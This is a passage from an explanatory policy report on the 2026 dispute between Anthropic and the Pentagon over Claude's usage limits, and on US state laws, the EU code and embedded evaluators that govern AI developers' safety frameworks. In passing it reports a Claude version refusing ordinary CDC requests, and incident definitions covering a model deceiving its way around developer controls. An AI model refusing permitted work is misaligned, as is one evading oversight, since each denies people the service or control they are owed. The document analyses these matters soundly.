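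Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be dangerous.

The two sides also disagreed about a possible waiver. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic would then have decided whether to grant the waiver, possibly during a battle. Michael later cited the offer as evidence that the company wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". His objection was fair, since a commander can't easily wait for a company's answer, though the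 two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage limits.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive military systems. He also said he might instead declare the company essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compel it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

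At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The company received his formal notice on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

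The Pentagon was relying heavily on Claude at the time. According to NOTUS, the model reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran. Anthropic's limits therefore still allowed extensive military use, including help with choosing targets as long as people made the final decisions.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

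In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company. The law behind this designation concerns an adversary who might sabotage a military system, and the government's account of that danger kept changing. In March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After the company showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it, the government argued instead that a future update might be poisoned.

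The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

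That worry is stronger if it is about a model refusing a request because of its training, rather than Anthropic switching the model off remotely. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the Pentagon used a separate version and tested each new model before approving it, so it had a chance to find such refusals beforehand.

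The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it had, and the majority in Washington rejected that claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had still not decided on the request in late November. Anthropic therefore entered December free of the government-wide ban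 and the boycott but still excluded from military contracts under the second law. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

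| | Anthropic's policy before the dispute | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Banned for lethal autonomous warfare | Banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Deliberate domestic surveillance banned, including with purchased data |
| How the company can check | It cannot see how the military uses the model | It runs its own safety software in the cloud and has cleared staff involved |

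The weapons clause depends on the Pentagon's own rules. It applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to choose each target. OpenAI says later changes can't loosen its limits because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. In the published text, however, only the weapons-testing requirement cites a dated version of the directive. "Department policy" has no date, so a lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

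OpenAI relies more on its technical setup than on this clause. Its models run only in the cloud, and it argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. It can also update the software that checks for banned uses and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Anthropic had no comparable way to check whether its limits were followed. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei nonetheless dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater".

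Within days, on 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance clause by adding a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from companies. An agency can learn a great deal about Americans from such data without a warrant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without a further change to the contract, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The word "intentionally" still leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as accidental.

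Outsiders cannot check the whole agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon. The government released a contract document to The Intercept that described military models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation after the reporters contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says it rejected that wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says the phrase is in no active contract with the company. The matching section of the 27 February agreement is entirely blacked out, so the public can't check whether the phrase is there.

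Even less is publicly known about the limits in Google's and xAI's contracts, including whether they kept any ban on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that both companies accepted "all lawful use" before OpenAI did and removed some restrictions built into their models. OpenAI, by contrast, supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual safeguards for the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. In September, The Intercept (2026) was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' classified-network contracts.

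### A waiver held by the customer

The Trump administration made its position in the dispute general policy on 5 June 2026 with NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that also ordered the rewrite of the autonomous weapons directive. The memorandum has two main terms for AI suppliers.

First, agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The rule binds agencies, which are supposed to impose it on companies through contracts or other means, so a company can still refuse the contract.

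This rule fits Anthropic's case poorly, because Lin found that the company had no way to disable a deployed model. The rule seems to apply more directly to OpenAI, whose safeguards depend on software that it runs and updates itself. If that software blocked a military request, OpenAI would arguably be preventing use of the system. The government could approve the software in advance, but OpenAI would then need permission to tighten its own safeguards. It is not publicly known whether the two sides have changed their agreement to deal with this.

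Second, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the memorandum's text is less explicit. A company that asks for a usage limit and then accepts a refusal may not have shown any such pattern.

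Agency heads can waive the second rule and keep working with such a company when this is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". A waiver can last at most a year. The agency head must report it in writing within 30 days to the President's national security adviser and his assistant for science and technology.

In earlier cases, governments and companies could waive their own restrictions. Under NSPM-11, a company sets the limits on use, but the government controls the waiver. The waiver suspends the penalty for having those limits and leaves the limits in place, so the government can keep buying a product it needs from a company it would otherwise drop.

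Officials might want such a waiver for Anthropic's Mythos model. Breaking Defense reported in June that the NSA was using Mythos and that the memorandum allowed a waiver for it. It is unclear whether anyone has granted one. The one-year limit may not restrain the agency much if the model remains useful, because the memorandum does not forbid renewing a waiver or require anyone else to agree to the renewal. Two presidential advisers would learn of each waiver, but the memorandum does not require notice to Congress or the public.

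The memorandum also forbids the government to use AI for unlawful surveillance, which is close to one of Anthropic's two limits. But Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight or reporting for this ban. The White House would receive a report on an agency that kept using Anthropic, but the memorandum requires no similar report on an agency that used AI to monitor Americans.

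### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's case rests on democratic authority. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes authority over the military as passing from voters to the President they elect, and from the President to the soldier. If a company's executives can forbid a lawful use, unelected people have a say in how the country fights. This argument is stronger because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed their rules on military use within about a year, without asking the public.

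On the practical side, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it was worrying for companies to make decisions in warfare that should be a state's responsibility.

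Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. For example, an engine maker that thinks its engine will fail at high altitude can refuse to certify it for that use, and the air force can buy another. Amodei made this kind of argument about autonomous weapons. His argument about surveillance was more political because it concerned what the government ought to do as well as what Claude could do reliably, so it is more open to the objection that voters should decide.

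But "lawful" is a weak limit when the customer writes many of the rules. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and a company that has agreed to any lawful use has agreed in advance to whatever the new version permits. In February, a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance or develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's two limits would not have blocked anything the department planned, and officials were mainly defending their freedom to change those plans later.

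Congress could settle much of this dispute by writing the limits into law, which would answer the complaint that unelected executives are setting them. According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

The two sides are closer in principle than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whatever supplier it likes. They disagree over whether the government may also punish a supplier for refusing.

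### What the punishment changed

The threatened punishment was far larger than the contract. Anthropic told the court that the measures Lin had suspended would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if reinstated. Even $2 billion would be ten times the most its $200 million agreement could have paid. If the Pentagon had simply bought from another company, Anthropic would have faced an ordinary commercial loss. Most of the danger came from the boycott, which would have forced contractors to choose between Anthropic and the military.

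Anthropic kept both limits anyway, which is stronger evidence of commitment than an untested promise. But on the same day that Hegseth gave his ultimatum, it removed a promise to pause from its safety framework. One possible reason for the difference is that the two limits were short and specific, and the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to sign their removal, which it could not do by reinterpreting a threshold. Anthropic had also argued for these limits in public, so customers and employees would have noticed if it gave in.

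The other companies' decisions are weaker evidence that punishment works. Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before it punished anyone, so they probably wanted the business. OpenAI had accepted the same principle for the unclassified platform earlier in February, and it told the government it opposed Anthropic's designation. The punishment may have more effect on companies that negotiate later. Anthropic warned in its rehearing request that the Washington ruling puts firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

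Anthropic's refusal also did little to keep AI out of the uses it objected to. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. A company can limit what its own model does, but a customer with several suppliers can take the same task to another one. The dispute may have helped indirectly, since OpenAI and the Pentagon added the ban on surveillance with purchased data while the dispute was in the news, but there is no proof that it led to the ban.

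Anthropic was also unusually well placed to refuse. It had large commercial revenues and a model that government agencies wanted, and it won court protection within a month. Retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting it. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military would have had much more to lose and far less help.

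## Do laws and outside assessors now limit how AI developers excuse themselves?

Since January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York's will gain the same power on 1 January 2027, and in Illinois the duty to follow a framework starts in 2028. All three states let a developer rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outside assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and can publish their conclusions, but the companies can remove evidence from what the assessors publish.

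### What the three states require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. Much of its text comes from the other two laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

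The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects model weights and uses outside testers.

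| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| May the company amend its framework at will? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must it explain a change? | Within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | The same |
| Is breaking its own framework a violation? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
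| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year |

The 30 days start when the change is made, so a company can act on a new rule for weeks before anyone outside sees it. OpenAI's newer framework uses the full 30 days, while Anthropic's policy allows no delay. The laws also leave "material" undefined, so the company is the first to judge whether it has to publish anything.

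The laws give some force to a developer's own amendment procedure. A framework must describe how the company revisits and updates it, and the company must then follow that procedure. If a developer promised 90 days' notice of any change and then rewrote its framework overnight, the Attorney General could argue that the change itself violated the framework. A company that wanted to make its commitments harder to abandon, as Lohmann's theory recommends, could use the statute to do so, though no state requires it to.

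### What happens to a company that breaks its framework

A breach is a civil violation, not a crime. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and lets only the Attorney General sue. Illinois has the same restriction, and New York's law gives private citizens no right to sue. A watchdog group that thinks a developer has broken a commitment can therefore publish its allegations, as the Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it can't sue under these laws.

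None of the three laws contains a waiver for emergencies or for a rival's recklessness. But a company's own framework can contain one, and a company that uses it correctly is still following its framework. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival's model and met all four conditions its framework sets for doing so, it would probably not break any promise that the law enforces.

If OpenAI lowered its safeguards without the public acknowledgement that the *Preparedness Framework* requires, it would depart from that framework, and a state could seek a penalty. OpenAI might reply that its framework under the law is the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has no rival clause. But the RAISE Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That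 definition is broad enough to include both documents, whatever OpenAI calls them.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that only just qualifies, with $500 million in annual revenue, earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. A state might seek several penalties for one episode, because the penalty provisions don't specify how to count violations. A lawsuit could harm the company more than the fine, by putting internal documents before a court and giving customers an official finding that the company broke its commitments.

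All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. This ban could cover a statement that is literally true but leaves the wrong impression, which was METR's complaint about the section on research speed in Anthropic's August risk report. A company can defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but the laws provide no similar defence for breaking the framework itself.

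### A departure is not an incident

The duty to report incidents looks like the place where a waiver would come to light, but it covers something else. In New York and Illinois, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
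- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The list doesn't include a decision to skip a promised safeguard, or the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its review of an autonomous weapon, but a developer that sets aside part of its framework has no equivalent duty to tell a state.

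Two other documents could show that a developer has departed from its framework. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company that had skipped a step would have to either admit it or leave it out and risk misleading readers. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months by default, but a company can set another reasonable schedule in California, or agree one with the regulator in New York. The summaries are confidential in New York and Illinois.

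### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will come closest to forcing a company to account for an undeclared waiver. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, including whether it followed its own framework. The auditor must describe in writing any material deviation and explain the rationale for it, even if the company made the exception privately.

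The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and may ban copying or even note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

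Redaction weakens the audit because even the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General get a redacted copy. The company may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report until five years after it withdraws the model. Investigators who sued could presumably demand the full report.

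Audits are also slow. If a company departs from its framework just after a yearly audit closes, the public might not read about it for 13 months or more, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

### What Europe adds

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on frameworks.

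A signatory may amend its framework without the Commission's approval, but every new version must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the new version. The AI Office learns of a change sooner than the American public must be told, and it sees the whole text, while the public may get only a summary.

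The code also addresses departures more directly than the American laws do. A signatory must reassess its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it has materially failed to follow the framework or is about to. It must record each lapse and the reason for it, and work out how to prevent more. It also promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria for that judgement itself, so it keeps much of the freedom it has under its own framework.

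The Commission's power to fine these companies began on 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million. The fine is for breaking the AI Act, not the code, so a signatory that departed from the code could still argue that it had met the law in another way. Even so, this is the only penalty among the four large enough to compete with the commercial reasons for releasing a model early.

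### Assessors inside the companies

Regulators can't punish a breach they never hear about, and the outsiders most likely to notice one now work in the companies' offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also supplied equipment and office space. When Amodei proposed such teams in September, he included verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments" in their job, so they should be looking for undisclosed exceptions to the framework.

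Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can now publish without Anthropic's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it.

Anthropic used neither power over that review. Under the newer terms it could not block METR's November study of research speed, but it redacted that study heavily. The most likely reason is that the evaluators had seen much more. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team had weeks of access to data and staff. An evaluator with deeper access will learn more secrets that the company has reason to protect, so a heavily redacted report can come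 from a better investigation than an unredacted one.

METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Some redactions, however, were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

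OpenAI made similar arrangements in November, announcing them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could do more harm than a redaction if the public didn't learn of a finding about a new model until after its launch.

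In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR. METR has acknowledged the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' employees. Gyges adds that accountants with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit.

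Gyges was writing before METR's November reports, which count against the first part of the argument. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a question that mattered to the company, and Anthropic let the conclusion stand. The point about revocation is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. An Illinois auditor will be in a stronger position in this respect, because a developer that goes without an audit breaks the law, though the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

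Even an assessor with secure access needs specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies seldom make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. For example, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An assessor can confirm that a company ran the test it promised, but may not be able to tell whether the result justified the release.

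### Which parts of the exit have moved outside

Of the five parts of a waiver clause, outsiders have taken over a good deal of disclosure and very little else.

| Part | What outsiders now set | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger standard | Nothing | When it may weaken a safeguard |
| Waiver authority | A duty to describe internal governance | Who makes the decision |
| Scope | The topics a framework must cover | Which safeguards can lapse, and for which models |
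| Duration | A yearly review of the framework | Whether an exception ever ends |
| Disclosure | Deadlines for publishing changes, a ban on misleading statements, audits in Illinois | Which changes are material, and what to redact |

A developer still interprets its own framework from day to day, but a court could now overrule it. If California's Attorney General took up a case like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge would have to choose between OpenAI's reading and the watchdog's. The ruling would depend in large part on how clearly the company had written the disputed passage.

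### A safeguard weakened the week before a launch

Suppose a developer's framework promises that software will check every request to its models for attempts to get help with biological weapons. Business customers complain that the software blocks harmless questions, so on 1 March 2028, a week before launching a new model, the company decides to stop screening their requests. All three state laws will be fully in force by then.

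| | If the company amends its framework on 1 March | If it leaves the text alone and stops screening anyway |
|---|---|---|
| California | It must publish the new text and a justification by 31 March | It faces a penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York | The same | It faces up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has a previous violation |
| Illinois | The same | The same penalties as New York, and the next auditor must describe a material deviation |
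| EU code | It must send the AI Office the full text, with a changelog, by 8 March | It must assess and record the lapse, and may face a fine under the AI Act |

All three states would also require the company to publish its report on the new model by launch day. That report must summarise the steps the company took under its framework, so the company couldn't safely claim to screen every request. But it could publish its justification for the change on 31 March, 23 days after customers began using the model. Nobody in the three state governments would have approved the change or needed to see it first.

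The laws leave unclear which version of the framework binds the company during those 23 days. The company must comply with the framework it publishes, and its website still shows the old promise until it posts the new version. An Attorney General could argue that the old text binds the company until then. The company could answer that the 30-day period exists so that it can change first and publish later. A cautious company would avoid the question by publishing before the launch, and the only drawback would be that any criticism would start earlier.

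In the second case, no state law would require the company to announce what it had done. An employee might report it. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks when they tell the authorities about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the act by their employer. An embedded assessor might also notice the exception. Otherwise, it could stay hidden until the Illinois audit.

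If the framework had instead promised only "appropriate" screening, the company could decide that no screening was appropriate for customers it had vetted. It would not have amended the framework and might not have broken it, so it would owe the public no justification, and an auditor might find no deviation.

### Does the duty reward vague promises?

That last case is the main objection to making developers follow their own frameworks. It is much easier to show that a company broke a promise to screen every request than a promise to screen appropriately. Penalties therefore give developers a reason to make weaker promises, and those that make the most specific ones face the most legal risk.

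Some evidence fits this prediction, but none of it is strong. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also announced its November training delay in an essay by its chief executive rather than in its framework. But Anthropic gave other reasons for dropping the promise, and the November steps were partly experimental, which is a sensible reason to keep them out of a formal policy for now.

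Defenders can reply that the laws discourage companies from making their promises vaguer, because a company that does so has to publish the new text and justify it. Critics can then compare the two versions, as Williams and Freund did with Anthropic's. This protects specific promises that a company has already made. It does much less to encourage new ones, since a developer that expects criticism for withdrawing a promise has a reason not to make it, and a company whose first framework is vague never has to explain withdrawing one.

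New York goes a little further than the other states. Its law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A framework with too little detail might not comply, and failing to publish a compliant one carries the same penalties as violating one. The state's new AI office, part of its financial regulator, can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could plausibly require developers to give prompt notice when they depart from their frameworks, which would close the largest gap in the current laws.

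State Senator Andrew Gounardes proposed a more direct remedy in May 2026. His bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), called for the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, strict enough to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would stop developers from lowering their legal duties just by promising less. Another Gounardes bill, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law*, provided for outside verifiers to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Without minimum standards, those verifiers could hold a developer only to what it had promised.
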